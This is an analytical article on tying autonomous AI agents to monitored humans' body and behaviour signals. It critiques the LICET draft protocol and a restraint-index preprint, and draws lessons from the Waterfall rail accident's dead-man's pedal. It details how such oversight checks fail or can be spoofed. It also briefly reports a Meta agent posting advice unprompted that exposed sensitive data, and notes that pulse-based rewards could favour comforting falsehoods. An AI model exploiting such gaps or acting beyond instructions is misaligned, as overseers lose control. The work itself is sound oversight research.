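# Human physiological and behavioural signals as a control on autonomous AI systems

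## How an AI system can be tied to a monitored person

Some designs for autonomous AI systems make the system's freedom to act depend on measurements of a person. A sensor or program takes a reading from the person responsible for the system, a rule compares the reading with a set limit, and the result allows, restricts or stops the AI's actions. The reading may be a physiological signal, which measures the body (heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity or pupil size, for example), or a behavioural signal, which measures what the person does, such as where they look, how they type or how hard they press a pedal. The designer hopes to infer from either kind of signal whether the person is present, awake, attentive, calm or willing.

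An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, might keep the books of a small charity. It prepares a transfer of €40,000 to a builder and asks the treasurer to approve it, which she does on her phone. Her watch then records her pulse and skin conductance for a minute, and software compares the readings with others from a day when she was calm. The bank receives the order only if the two sets of readings are close enough. Otherwise, the software discards her approval, even if she meant to give it. *LICET* (Pereira, 2026), a draft internet protocol, specifies a check of this general kind.

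Suppose the charity already paid the same bill last week. If the treasurer is calm but has forgotten this, she passes the check and the builder is paid twice. She could refuse the payment even without the watch if she remembered. Whether the watch adds to her control of the agent depends on what that control consists of.

### What oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as an arrangement in which one or more people, called overseers, supervise a system and usually have the authority to change how it runs or what results from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. Oversight is effective, on this definition, to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.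 The definition allows for technology that supports the overseer, so a sensor can serve oversight. But a bodily reaction such as a jump in pulse is not deliberate, so it cannot replace a person who watches and decides.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The first is causal power, which means that she can do something that changes the outcome, such as pressing a stop button that works (a broken button is only a "pseudo-option"). The second is epistemic access, which means that she knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to choose the right one. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can take self-control away, and so can a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions,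 which means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly fails this condition.

They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. This is a conceptual proposal aimed only at reducing risk, and they allow that other aims could yield other definitions.

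The case of Stanislav Petrov fits the four conditions well. In 1983 he was on duty in the Soviet air defence forces when the warning system reported a nuclear attack. According to Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), he had 30 minutes, understood the limits of the machine's analysis and judged the alarm a malfunction. He didn't need a low heart rate to do this, and a rule that discounted the judgment of any officer outside his calm range might well have discounted Petrov's. Leins and Kaspersen use the story to make a different point. They doubt that a person watching a modern system could do the same, because the system acts in milliseconds and people grow bored. Their article is an opinion piece that cites no particular studies, but Gaube and colleagues, who draw on research in human-automation interaction, also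 find that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

Body signals reveal much more about some of the four conditions than others. They are best suited to measuring self-control, because tiredness and intoxication are physical as well as mental states. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a hindrance to self-control, epistemic access and fitting intentions, so a good measure of it would be useful. Epistemic access is harder to measure. An eye tracker can record that the treasurer looked at the builder's name, but not whether the treasurer knows that the charity has already paid him.

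Fitting intentions are harder still. An embezzler may be calm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of interfaces and jobs, concedes that designers may not be able to prevent people with ill intentions from overseeing badly. Causal power comes from buttons, permissions and authority, not from the body, and a badly placed check can even reduce it. If the treasurer needed a calm pulse to halt a payment as well as to approve one, the watch could stop her from halting it just when something had alarmed her.

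### From sensor to action

Five links connect the body to the AI system: a sensor, a feature, an inferred state, a rule and an action. The sensor produces raw data, such as a trace of light reflected by blood in the wrist. Software reduces the data to a feature, which is a number such as heartbeats per minute. A model or a convention turns the feature into a claim about the person's state, for example that she is anxious. A rule specifies how the AI system should respond to the claim, and the system then acts or does not.

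Some invented numbers make this concrete. The treasurer's calm readings average 70 beats per minute, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 5. Today her watch records 84. Her score is the distance from the average in units of that spread:

z = (84 − 70) / 5 = 2.8

The rule rejects any score above 2, so her approval fails with a score of 2.8. The arithmetic is correct, but the designer supplied the interpretation that the score means anxiety.

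Few systems of this sort have moved from research into wide use. Novak's *Engineering Issues in Physiological Computing* attributes this to practical problems with hardware, signal processing, psychophysiological inference and the design of the feedback loop. These problems correspond fairly closely to the stages of the chain from sensor to rule. At the sensor, arm movement can corrupt the reading, contact can be lost, or someone else may be wearing the watch. A feature can average away the event that matters, as when a one-minute mean hides a two-second lapse. The system can also infer the wrong state from a correct feature, for example by classifying the treasurer as anxious when she has just run for a bus. Even if she is anxious, a rule that discards her decision for that reason can be wrong, since some anxiety about a payment of €40,000 is reasonable.

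A monitored person's signals cannot prevent an irreversible action that an agent takes before sending its request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such an exchange "notification rather than control".

Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, which deals with systems that track the condition of people running machines, describes the gap at each step. Valid measurements do not establish a person's mental state, a defensible guess about that state does not establish that danger lies ahead, and a forecast of danger does not show that intervening will help.

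*Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, a systematic review, found that most of the systems it covered switched between two levels and only four adjusted by degrees. In one of the reviewed studies, the adaptive system did not improve participants' experience, and they reported more negative effects. The review suggests that crude switching may disrupt more than it helps, but a single study is weak evidence for this.

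Small failure rates also compound across the links. If each of the five links holds in 95 percent of cases and failures are independent, the whole chain holds in about 77 percent of cases (0.95⁵).

### Five ways to use the signal

A permission check lets the AI take a given action only if the person's signals pass a test at that moment. For example, a phone may require a fingerprint before it makes a payment. Payment schemes now apply this kind of check to AI agents. In one called Verifiable Intent, a shopper must complete a biometric step before an agent can finish a purchase, according to an account published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. The step creates a cryptographic link between the shopper and what the agent does for her.

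A passed check can certify very little. *A-Tag* (Gharib, 2026) describes a system from the company Aerendir Mobile that uses tiny movements shaped by human motor control to attach a tag to a digital file. The tag is evidence of liveness, meaning that the measurement came from a living person at that moment and not from a recording or a simulation. It does not show who the person was or what the file contains. Gharib reports success above 99 percent for images, but that figure measures recovery of the tag after somebody has altered the image, not whether the person had looked at it.

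According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents now carry out chains of action too long for people to approve each step. It recommends that designers require human decisions at defined points, chosen based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. A permission check at those points does not cover the actions in between.

A presence condition lets the AI run only while a signal from the person continues. Many lawnmowers work this way, with an engine that stops when the user lets go of a bar. The check is continuous, but it doesn't show whether the person is paying attention, since a user can hold the bar while thinking about something else.

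An autonomy adjustment gives the AI more or less freedom to act depending on the person's measured state, much as some treadmills slow down when the runner's heart rate passes a target. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* describes an early version that NASA built in the 1990s. The system analysed people's brain activity through electroencephalography (EEG, a recording from electrodes on the scalp) while they did simulated aviation tasks. To prevent complacency and inattention, it selectively switched off automation so that the operator had to take part again. A designer more worried about overload than boredom would choose the opposite rule and have the machine take over work when the operator struggled.

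*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends graduated autonomy, but there an agent gains autonomy as it demonstrates reliability. This is easy to confuse with basing autonomy on the overseer's condition, but the two ideas rest on different evidence, since an overseer being well rested does not make the agent more reliable.

A correction signal is a person's reaction to a particular AI action, used to stop or reverse that action or to retrain the system. When a listener skips a song, the song stops and the music service changes what it will play in future. A bodily version would treat a wince or a startle as a skip. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: in aviation the person must prevent harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning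 people's interactions become material for further training. A correction signal can both stop a harm and supply training data. A misread wince is therefore more harmful than a misread fingerprint, because the error may persist in the system's later behaviour.

The signal can also serve as the AI's reward, which is the number a system learns to raise in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A video app that learns to pick whatever keeps people watching already uses a behavioural signal this way. Unlike a correction signal, which applies to one action at a time, a reward sets the aim of all the system's actions. Training then favours anything that moves the reading in the rewarded direction. If the system is rewarded for lowering a person's pulse, a comforting falsehood may work as well as solving their problem.

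### From the signal back to the state

Nearly all these uses require somebody to infer a person's state from a signal, but experiments usually run in the opposite direction. An experimenter frightens volunteers and finds more sweat on their palms. This shows that fear tends to produce sweat, but not that a person with sweaty palms is afraid, because heat, exercise and pleasant excitement also produce sweat. *Inferring Psychological Significance from Physiological Signals*, by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary, set out this problem in 1990.

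Inferring a person's state from bodily signals is even harder for emotions, because emotions are only loosely tied to particular bodily responses. *Improving Challenge/Skill Ratio in a Multimodal Interface*, which adapted a game to its players' bodily signals and performance, notes that each emotional state has a probable set of bodily responses, but that it remains unclear which emotion goes with which exact pattern. Inferring a state from a signal is safe only where the setting rules out other causes of the signal. A modest claim ("a living hand is on the bar") is therefore better supported than an ambitious one ("this woman approves freely"), even if the sensors are equally good.

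Where other causes remain possible, the question becomes one of probability, and three numbers settle it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases of a state that a test detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of people or sessions without the state that the test wrongly flags. The base rate is how common the state is among all the cases tested. Bayes' rule combines them. In words: the probability that the state is present, given a flag, equals the share of all cases that are true and flagged, divided by the share of all cases that are flagged. In symbols, with S for the state and + for a flag:

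P(S | +) = P(+ | S) · P(S) / [ P(+ | S) · P(S) + P(+ | not S) · P(not S) ]

Here P(+ | S) is the sensitivity, P(+ | not S) the false-alarm rate and P(S) the base rate.

When defects are rare, a test can detect most of them and still be wrong about most of the items it flags. For example, if 20 of a factory's 1,000 tiles are cracked, the base rate is 2 percent. A test with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent flags 18 of the 20 cracked tiles and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged tiles, or 27 percent, are cracked.

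If the same test is run on a batch in which half the tiles are cracked, it flags 450 cracked tiles and 25 sound ones, so a flag is right 95 percent of the time. A laboratory study in which volunteers spend half their sessions in the state of interest resembles this batch. A working office, where most people are fit for work on most days, may be much closer to the ordinary batch. An accuracy figure from the laboratory is therefore of little use for judging a monitored overseer without the base rate for her workplace.

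A pass should be interpreted with the same care. In the ordinary batch, 98 percent of the tiles were sound before testing, so finding only 2 cracked tiles among the 933 that pass is less impressive than it sounds.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. A body sensor adds a second detector, but it monitors the overseer, so even a correct reading is only indirect evidence about the AI. Suppose an alert overseer catches 80 percent of an agent's faulty transfers, a tired one catches 50 percent, and overseers are tired in a tenth of sessions. Without a sensor, they catch 77 percent of the faults. If a sensor spots 90 percent of the tired sessions and each is handed to an alert colleague, with no other drawbacks, the catch rate rises to just under 80 percent, and about one faulty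 transfer in five still goes through.

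## The argument for such controls, and two proposals from 2026

The case for making an AI agent depend on a person's body or behaviour has five premises:

1. Oversight needs a person who is present, able, attentive and free.
2. Passwords, passkeys and digital signatures do not check whether the person is in that condition.
3. The body and behaviour carry information about it.
4. Designers can make the measurement hard to forge.
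5. An AI system that acts on the measurement is safer than one that ignores it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Even an informative signal is no use if a thief can fake it or if the rule attached to it does more harm than good. Later sections test them against evidence and hard cases.

### The support for each premise

The best argument that oversight depends on the overseer's condition comes from the four requirements set out by Sterz and colleagues. A treasurer who is absent or exhausted may not meet them. A treasurer threatened by a thief may not meet them either, because she cannot choose freely between the options on her screen.

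Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, adds that people who design shutdown mechanisms tend to take the operator's condition for granted. Kim's example is Vincent Conitzer's framework, which sets four conditions for a safe shutdown: the system recognises danger, the system values halting, the operator stays rational, and a restart requires deliberate human judgment. Kim doubts that operators stay the same under long use of AI, and cites two studies. Among 301 adults in the United States, using AI came before feeling close to it, and among 234 university students in Singapore, habitual use predicted growing attachment. The American study was cross-sectional (it compared people at one point in time), so it is poor evidence about which came first. The Singaporean study is better evidence because it followed people over time, but people who feel attached to an AI system may still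 be able to switch it off.

The claim about passwords and passkeys is easier to defend. A password shows that somebody knows a secret. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. It shows that the owner's device is present, and usually that the owner is too. A digital signature shows that someone holding a private key signed a particular message. A thief who coerces the treasurer can defeat all three, because she can still type her password, unlock her device and sign.

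Andrew Bud, who runs the identity company iProov, applies this point to AI agents in Biometric Update's *iProov warns of ‘accountability vacuum’ with rise of autonomous AI agents*. He says passkey standards, one-time codes and push notifications all assume that a human is present, and that they verify identity and permission but not intent. Bud has a commercial interest in this argument, but the gap is real. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has the same gap. Its biometric step draws on the passkey standards, according to the FIDO Alliance account, and a shopper can complete that step under threat.

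iProov wants oversight to include a person with the authority to decide, enough context for a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity. None of these requires measuring stress or fatigue, so the gap is not by itself an argument for body sensors.

Heart-rate variability is one of the better-studied examples of information that the body carries. The gaps between heartbeats lengthen and shorten all the time as nerves slow the heart and speed it up. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). If four successive gaps last 800, 830, 810 and 840 milliseconds, the changes from one to the next are 30, −20 and 30, and

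RMSSD = √[(30² + 20² + 30²) / 3] ≈ 27 milliseconds

RMSSD mainly reflects the activity of the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, and suits short recordings, according to IEEE's *Heart rate variability*. Acute stress tends to reduce that activity, so a low RMSSD can be a sign of stress. *Heart rate variability as a dual-use digital biomarker* (Burlacu, Brinza, Geman and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from medicine and defence and treats heart rate variability as a marker for both patient care and performance at work.

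*Heart rate variability coefficient of variation during sleep as a digital biomarker* (2026) uses nearly two million readings from more than 21,000 people to measure how much a person's heart-rate variability fluctuates from day to day. People with larger fluctuations tended to drink more alcohol, move less, and sleep for shorter and less regular hours. Sleep and alcohol both affect an overseer's fitness, so these findings support the argument for such controls. But the same people also tended to be older and heavier, and an association across thousands of people is weak evidence of whether a particular treasurer is fit to approve a payment on a given afternoon.

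Faking a body check is harder than using a stolen password, because the forger has to produce a plausible stream of measurements at the right moment. Attestation, in which a device supplies evidence about its hardware and software, makes forgery harder still. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a group working on it. The group's *Remote ATtestation procedureS* concerns a party that has to rely on a distant device, as the treasurer's bank relies on her watch. The bank can appraise the evidence and reject readings from a program that imitates a watch. However, the evidence is only about the device, so it would not reveal that a calm accomplice was wearing the watch.

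The premise that acting on the measurement makes the AI safer has its best support in costs. A wrong refusal often costs far less than a wrong payment. Suppose that a bad approval loses the charity its €40,000, while holding up a good payment costs €100 in time and late fees. If p is the probability that a flagged approval is bad, refusing it saves money on average when

p × 40,000 > (1 − p) × 100

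This holds whenever p is above about 0.25 percent, or one in 400, so a flag could be worth heeding even if it were wrong 99 times in 100.

If more than one in 400 of all approvals were bad, the same calculation would justify delaying every payment, whatever the watch showed, and the charity would do better to ask for a second signature. The watch is useful only if more than one in 400 of the approvals it flags are bad and fewer than one in 400 of the others are. The refusal also has to prevent the loss, not just postpone it. If the treasurer has forgotten last week's payment to the builder, she will probably approve the duplicate tomorrow. Where delay is dangerous, as with an urgent medicine, a wrong refusal can do more harm than a wrong approval.

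A separate argument favours checks before an AI system acts. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, points out in *The AI Intervention Layer* that a log can reveal that a system drew on documents its user had no right to see, but only after the system has given its answer. In this example, however, the useful check is on the user's access rights, not on physiological or behavioural signals.

A case at Meta shows how a check of physiological signals could miss a problem with an agent. According to Biometric Update, citing a report in The Information, an employee asked an in-house agent to look at a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer in an internal forum without being told to. The colleague followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data for hours. Nothing in the account suggests that either employee was absent, exhausted or under threat, so their pulses would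 probably have been normal.

### How LICET works

*LICET* is an attempt to turn the whole argument into a working protocol. Christian Rodrigues Pereira of eColabs, a Brazilian company, submitted it to the IETF as an Internet-Draft, and the version of 2 July 2026 expires on 3 January 2027. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and the IETF does not endorse these drafts or give them formal status. A draft may gain standing if, for instance, a working group adopts it, but LICET is an individual submission.

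The July version replaced a quite different one from three days earlier. In the June version, the watch measured for 10 seconds and the same limits applied to everybody. A heart rate above 130 with an RMSSD below 20 milliseconds counted as a high risk of coercion, and a heart rate above 100 with an RMSSD below 35 counted as a medium risk. Either led to refusal. Pereira conceded in that version that such limits could wrongly flag people whose hearts are always fast and miss coercion in highly trained people. The limits would also miss any victim whose heart rate stayed at 100 or below.

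The July version requires at least 60 seconds of measurement, because Pereira considers RMSSD unreliable over shorter periods, and compares each person's readings with her own calm baseline. The treasurer must first record that baseline in at least five sessions of at least three minutes each, spread over at least three days. She must be at rest during each session, with no exercise in the previous half hour and no stimulants in the previous two hours. The baseline expires after 30 days. The only evidence that she was calm is her own word, so Pereira tells implementers not to treat the baseline as authoritative.

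To pay the builder, the agent sends the LICET server a request that lists the action, agent, target and time. The server then signals the watch to start measuring.

The opening test is for identity. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and the shape of the sharp spike in each beat depends on the anatomy of the heart, so it differs between people. Software turns today's trace and an enrolled one into two lists of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

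ρ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists term by term and adds the products, and the denominator corrects for how large the lists' values are. A score of 1 means that the lists have the same proportions. Pereira recommends a minimum of 0.85 but leaves the choice of a standard set of trace features to future work. Until that set exists, 0.85 has no fixed meaning, because the same two people's heart traces might score 0.95 on one set of features and 0.6 on another.

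Next, a liveness test requires the treasurer's skin conductance to exceed a threshold relative to her baseline, on the reasoning that active sweat glands belong to a living body. Pereira gives no value for the threshold. If the device has no skin conductance sensor, the server records the omission and continues. This could happen often, because most consumer wearables lack the sensor, including the Apple Watch, which Pereira names as the device for the heart trace.

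A kidnapper might drug the treasurer to make her seem calm, so the server also refuses if her signals match any of three patterns that Pereira associates with drugs. The pattern for opioids is slow breathing, warm skin and low heart-rate variability. For drugs such as atropine, it is dry, warm skin and high variability. For beta-blockers, which dampen the effects of adrenaline, it is unusually little tremor and a heart rate more than 15 percent above baseline. Beta-blockers ordinarily slow the heart, so this combination may be rare even in people who have taken them.

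The central test measures how far the treasurer is from her calm baseline. It uses five signals: RMSSD, the level of skin conductance, the rate of brief jumps in skin conductance, skin temperature, and a fine tremor of 8 to 12 cycles per second. The server expresses each as a number of standard deviations from her baseline average, like the score of 2.8 for her pulse in the earlier example. It then combines them into one number, the Mahalanobis distance:

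D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the list of today's five scores and μ is the list of their calm averages. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the scores vary and how far they vary together, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying by the inverse keeps two signals that usually rise together from counting twice. If the five signals varied independently, the formula would reduce to the square root of the sum of the squared scores:

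D = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² + z₅²)

The recommended limit is 2.5. If each of the treasurer's five scores is 1.2, none is unusual alone, but D is √(5 × 1.44), or about 2.7, and the server refuses. If one score is 2.4 and the rest are exactly average, D is 2.4 and she passes. The limit would turn away many calm people (the calculation is in the section on consent).

The test also measures how far a reading is from the baseline, but not in which direction. A treasurer who is much more relaxed than on her baseline days can be as far from the average as one who is terrified. If the server refuses in either case, it accurately labels the refusal a "state anomaly".

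The formula also fails with the minimum baseline of five sessions. The matrix S is calculated from the treasurer's sessions, each of which gives one point in five dimensions. Five points can vary around their average in at most four dimensions, just as two points on a sheet of paper always lie on a single line. S therefore has no inverse, and D cannot be calculated. An implementer would need at least six sessions, and many more for a stable estimate, or a mathematical workaround that Pereira does not supply.

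Pereira argues that an attacker would have to manipulate five independent signals at once, and that each extra signal makes this exponentially harder. But the signals are not independent. They can vary together, which is why the formula includes S, and two of the five come from the same sweat glands. Only heart-rate variability is required in every deployment, so on some devices an attacker would face fewer than five signals.

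The server assesses mental fitness mostly by blood oxygen. If the treasurer's level is below 90 percent, the server classes her as cognitively impaired and refuses. Severe lack of oxygen impairs thinking, but so can alcohol, a sleepless night or dementia, all of which can leave blood oxygen normal.

If she passes every test, the server ties the result to this one payment. It runs the action, agent, target and time through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short code, which comes out quite different if one character changes. It then signs that code together with her heart rate, blood oxygen and RMSSD, using a new key for each request. The agent therefore cannot use a pass for €40,000 to send €400,000. Tying the result to the payment is the soundest part of the design, and it would work equally well with an ordinary approval button.

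The timing suggests that the draft needs more work. Pereira recommends that servers reject requests whose timestamps are off by more than 60 seconds. The measurement alone takes at least that long, so a server that checked the timestamp after the measurement would reject almost every request.

Finally, the server adds an entry to a ledger and sends the agent its authorisation. The entry holds the result, the supposed risk of coercion, the cognitive state and a proof that an auditor can check without seeing the body readings. Each entry's code depends on the code before it:

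Lₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ ‖ Lₙ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ means that the server joins the two pieces of text. If someone later changes entry 40, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An auditor can therefore detect tampering, but the chain does not protect against an entry that was wrong when the server wrote it.

At no point in these steps does the treasurer see the payment or approve it. Pereira mentions manual confirmation once, for sessions in which the treasurer's resting heart rate or skin conductance is far from its baseline. Under the protocol as written, the agent could send its request while she was reading a novel, and the server would authorise the payment if the watch's readings indicated that she was calm. A real deployment would presumably add an approval button, but then she would express her intention by pressing it, and the body readings would at most be a reason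 to doubt that intention.

*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, treats intent as something a person declares. The person signs a statement of what the agent may do, and a cryptographic link ties the agent's action to that statement before the agent acts.

### LICET's claims and the evidence for them

Pereira compares LICET with four existing mechanisms, and only LICET has a "yes" in every column:

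| Mechanism | Identity | Liveness | Coercion-free | Cognitively intact | Drug-resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Static biometric | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| FIDO2 or passkey | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Digital signature | yes | no | no | no | no |
| LICET | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "yes" for "coercion-free" conflicts with the rest of the draft. Pereira writes that the distance test "does not claim to detect coercion with certainty" and that LICET does not make coercion impossible. Pereira's stated aim is to make coercion so difficult and complicated that somebody else, such as a witness or a doctor, is more likely to notice it. That aim is reasonable, but it justifies at most the table's mark for partial success, which Pereira gives to passwords under identity.

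"Cognitively intact" is an even bigger claim. The blood-oxygen test and the drug patterns stand behind it, and neither tests memory, attention or judgment.

The server must also report the risk of coercion as low, medium or high. The June version had a rule for choosing the level, but the July version dropped the rule without replacing it, so two companies could follow the July version and report different risks from the same readings.

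Pereira reports no trial and no error rates. The public server and open-source code are evidence that a programmer can build something like LICET, but not that it can tell a free approval from a forced one. The reference list includes WESAD, a dataset for detecting stress with wearable sensors, but Pereira reports no test on it. Even a good result on WESAD would only show that LICET can tell stress from calm, and people can feel stress about something they chose freely. For example, the draft cites Brantigan's 1982 paper on beta-blockers and stage fright, but a pianist with stage fright has usually chosen to perform.

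A proper test would have volunteers approve similar requests, some freely and some under pressure, and count how often LICET refused each kind. Ethics rules would limit how much pressure experimenters could apply, so the results would be weak evidence about a kidnapping, though still far better than the existing evidence.

### Restraint without reading minds

*From Interpretation to Restraint*, a preprint dated 22 January 2026, argues that guessing people's intentions or emotions is unreliable when they are physically or mentally unstable, which is also when an AI system's mistakes are hardest to undo. It therefore proposes using body signals only to reduce what the AI may do, without attributing any emotion or intention to the person.

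The reduction depends on the Human System Volatility Index, which combines heart-rate variability, sleep fragmentation (how broken a person's sleep is), blood pressure variability and blood sugar instability. As the index crosses fixed thresholds, the system changes how much initiative the AI takes, how complex its output is, how persuasive it may be, and how far its actions must be reversible. Steady readings never give the AI more freedom than it started with.

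The preprint's abstract gives no weights or thresholds, but an invented example shows how such an index could work. Each input gets a score from 0 (steady) to 1 (very unstable), and the index is their average. A man with diabetes scores 0.4 for heart-rate variability, 0.8 for sleep, 0.5 for blood pressure and 0.9 for blood sugar, so his index is 0.65. Above 0.5, his AI assistant may answer questions but may not start tasks or try to change his mind. Above 0.7, it is also limited to actions he can undo.

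The design also includes a forecast, which uses an upper bound instead of a probability. If the man's index could rise by up to 0.1 in the next hour, the assistant would treat it as 0.75 now and apply the stricter limits early. The forecast uses no machine learning, so an auditor could recalculate every decision by hand.

This proposal avoids LICET's most serious problem because it does not certify consent, so a calm reading cannot authorise a payment. A false alarm usually leaves the man with a duller assistant for a while, which is a minor harm.

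It still relies on some inference. Broken sleep is a reason to make an AI less persuasive only if people who have slept badly are easier to mislead or worse at deciding. That is a claim about their minds, even if the system never labels them "anxious" or "confused". Fixed thresholds make the system's behaviour predictable, but somebody still has to show that they are set correctly. For example, if the index relied on day-to-day swings in heart-rate variability, older and heavier people would tend to get a more restricted assistant, regardless of how sound their judgment was.

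Restraint can also be dangerous. Suppose the man's blood sugar falls sharply at night. This raises his index, which stops the assistant from acting on its own initiative, so it may fail to call for help. An exception for emergencies would cover this case, but the designer would have to decide in advance which readings should make the assistant do less and which should make it do more.

The preprint describes the arrangement as opt-in and revocable, which respects the person's choice. But the restraint is only really revocable if the man can switch it off while his index is high, and then he may lose it when he most needs it.

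It is also unclear whether this amounts to oversight. In clinical use, the person whose body sets the limits may be a patient, with no responsibility for supervising the AI. Tighter limits on the AI's actions leave fewer errors for an overseer to catch, but they do not help anyone notice an error.

The abstract reports no trial, data or error rate, and the claim that the design fits the EU's AI Act comes from the preprint itself. A trial could give half of a group of people with unstable readings a restricted assistant and the other half an ordinary one, then compare the harm in each group. It would have to count the harm an assistant causes by doing too little.

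## Presence: whether a person is there and responding

A person is present if they are at the controls now. This is the least that a sensor can try to establish about an overseer, and it doesn't show whether they are the right person, awake or paying attention. A stranger at the treasurer's desk is present, and so is a night watchman who is asleep in his chair or planning his holiday. A stricter test also requires a response to a prompt, which the sleeping watchman would fail and the daydreaming one would probably pass.

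### How the dead-man's pedal works

Railways used presence conditions long before software did. The Australian Rail Track Corporation defines a dead-man's device as one that reacts when a continuous input from the driver stops. On Sydney's Tangara trains, according to the New South Wales Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had to hold a foot pedal in a central position, keep a handle twisted, or do both. If he let go of the handle without a foot correctly on the pedal, the train cut its power and applied the emergency brake. Too much pressure on the pedal had the same effect as too little, so a driver who slumped forward and pushed it to the floor could also stop the train.

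A dead man's pedal detects only force. Its designer assumes that a muscle is producing the force and that the driver is therefore conscious, but a heavy bag or a limp leg can also hold the pedal down. Vigilance devices therefore require a fresh response at intervals, which a limp leg cannot give. The driver has to press a button or work one of the controls within a set time. Otherwise a light comes on, then an alarm sounds, and finally the brakes go on.

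### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train with no vigilance device left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, carrying 47 passengers and two crew. The driver collapsed shortly afterwards, and the train kept accelerating at full power. Two kilometres from the station, it overturned at about 117 kilometres per hour on a curve where any speed above about 110 would tip it over. The driver and six passengers died.

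According to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the commission found that the driver had a sudden cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs kept the pedal in position. The Ministry's separate investigation found both conclusions only probable. Nobody had switched on the train's data loggers, so the investigators reconstructed the journey from other evidence. They found no sign that the brakes came on before the crash.

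The investigators also measured the pedals on this train and five other Tangaras. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 or 10 kilograms, but keeping it set took only 39 to 54 newtons. They then asked three police volunteers, chosen to match the driver's height and weight (about 118 kg), to slump in a simulator as if unconscious. The tests showed that a person above 110 kg with both feet well forward could hold the pedal with the weight of their legs alone. Someone of the driver's size could do it with one foot and crossed legs.

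In a 2010 paper for a railway engineering conference, Matthew Squair and Suresh Panicker estimated that 44 percent of Sydney train drivers had legs heavy enough to hold the pedal down. That seems high given the investigators' threshold of 110 kg body weight, unless nearly half the drivers weighed more than that or lighter legs could also hold the pedal in some postures. If the figure is right, and drivers of every weight were equally likely to collapse, the pedal could have missed up to 44 percent of collapses. The real share might be higher, because heavier people, whose collapse the pedal was most likely to miss, also have more heart disease. The Waterfall driver was obese and had severely narrowed arteries.

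The railway had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor wrote to the manager of the Tangara project that the weight of his legs held the pedal when he put his feet at the front. The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver above 115 kg. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a left-wing news site, reported testimony from a witness named Anderson, who had recommended a vigilance device for the Tangaras. He said a railway committee had dismissed the idea because it believed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot loose. The Ministry's investigators got the same results when they repeated some of their simulator tests on a moving Tangara.

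Some drivers deliberately held the pedal down by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators checked a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Nothing suggests that the Waterfall driver did this. A stiffer pedal would have been harder to hold down by accident but more tiring to use. *Driver-Centred Safety Device*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, describes a survey of 950 Southern Railway drivers that raised concerns about muscle and joint complaints from using the pedal. The drivers objected to its awkward angle and the force needed to press it.

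The pedal at Waterfall was working, and it passed its tests after the crash. Its signal stayed the same when the driver's condition changed because his weight, rather than his muscles, was now holding the pedal in position. Any presence condition can fail this way if something other than the person can keep the signal going. For example, a login can stay open after the user has gone home.

### Timing and habit

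A vigilance device would probably have prevented the accident. The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and the fastest devices, which take account of the train's speed and the driver's actions, could complete their cycle in under 60. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the type used on another Sydney fleet would have slowed the train enough to prevent the accident. On other stretches of track, however, a train might overturn before even the fastest device could react, so the Ministry's investigators did not consider vigilance devices a complete backup.

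The delay matters even more for a machine that acts faster than a train. If a system takes r actions per second and the timer allows T seconds without a response, it can take up to r × T actions after the person has gone. With a 60-second timer, an AI agent that deletes ten files a second could delete 600.

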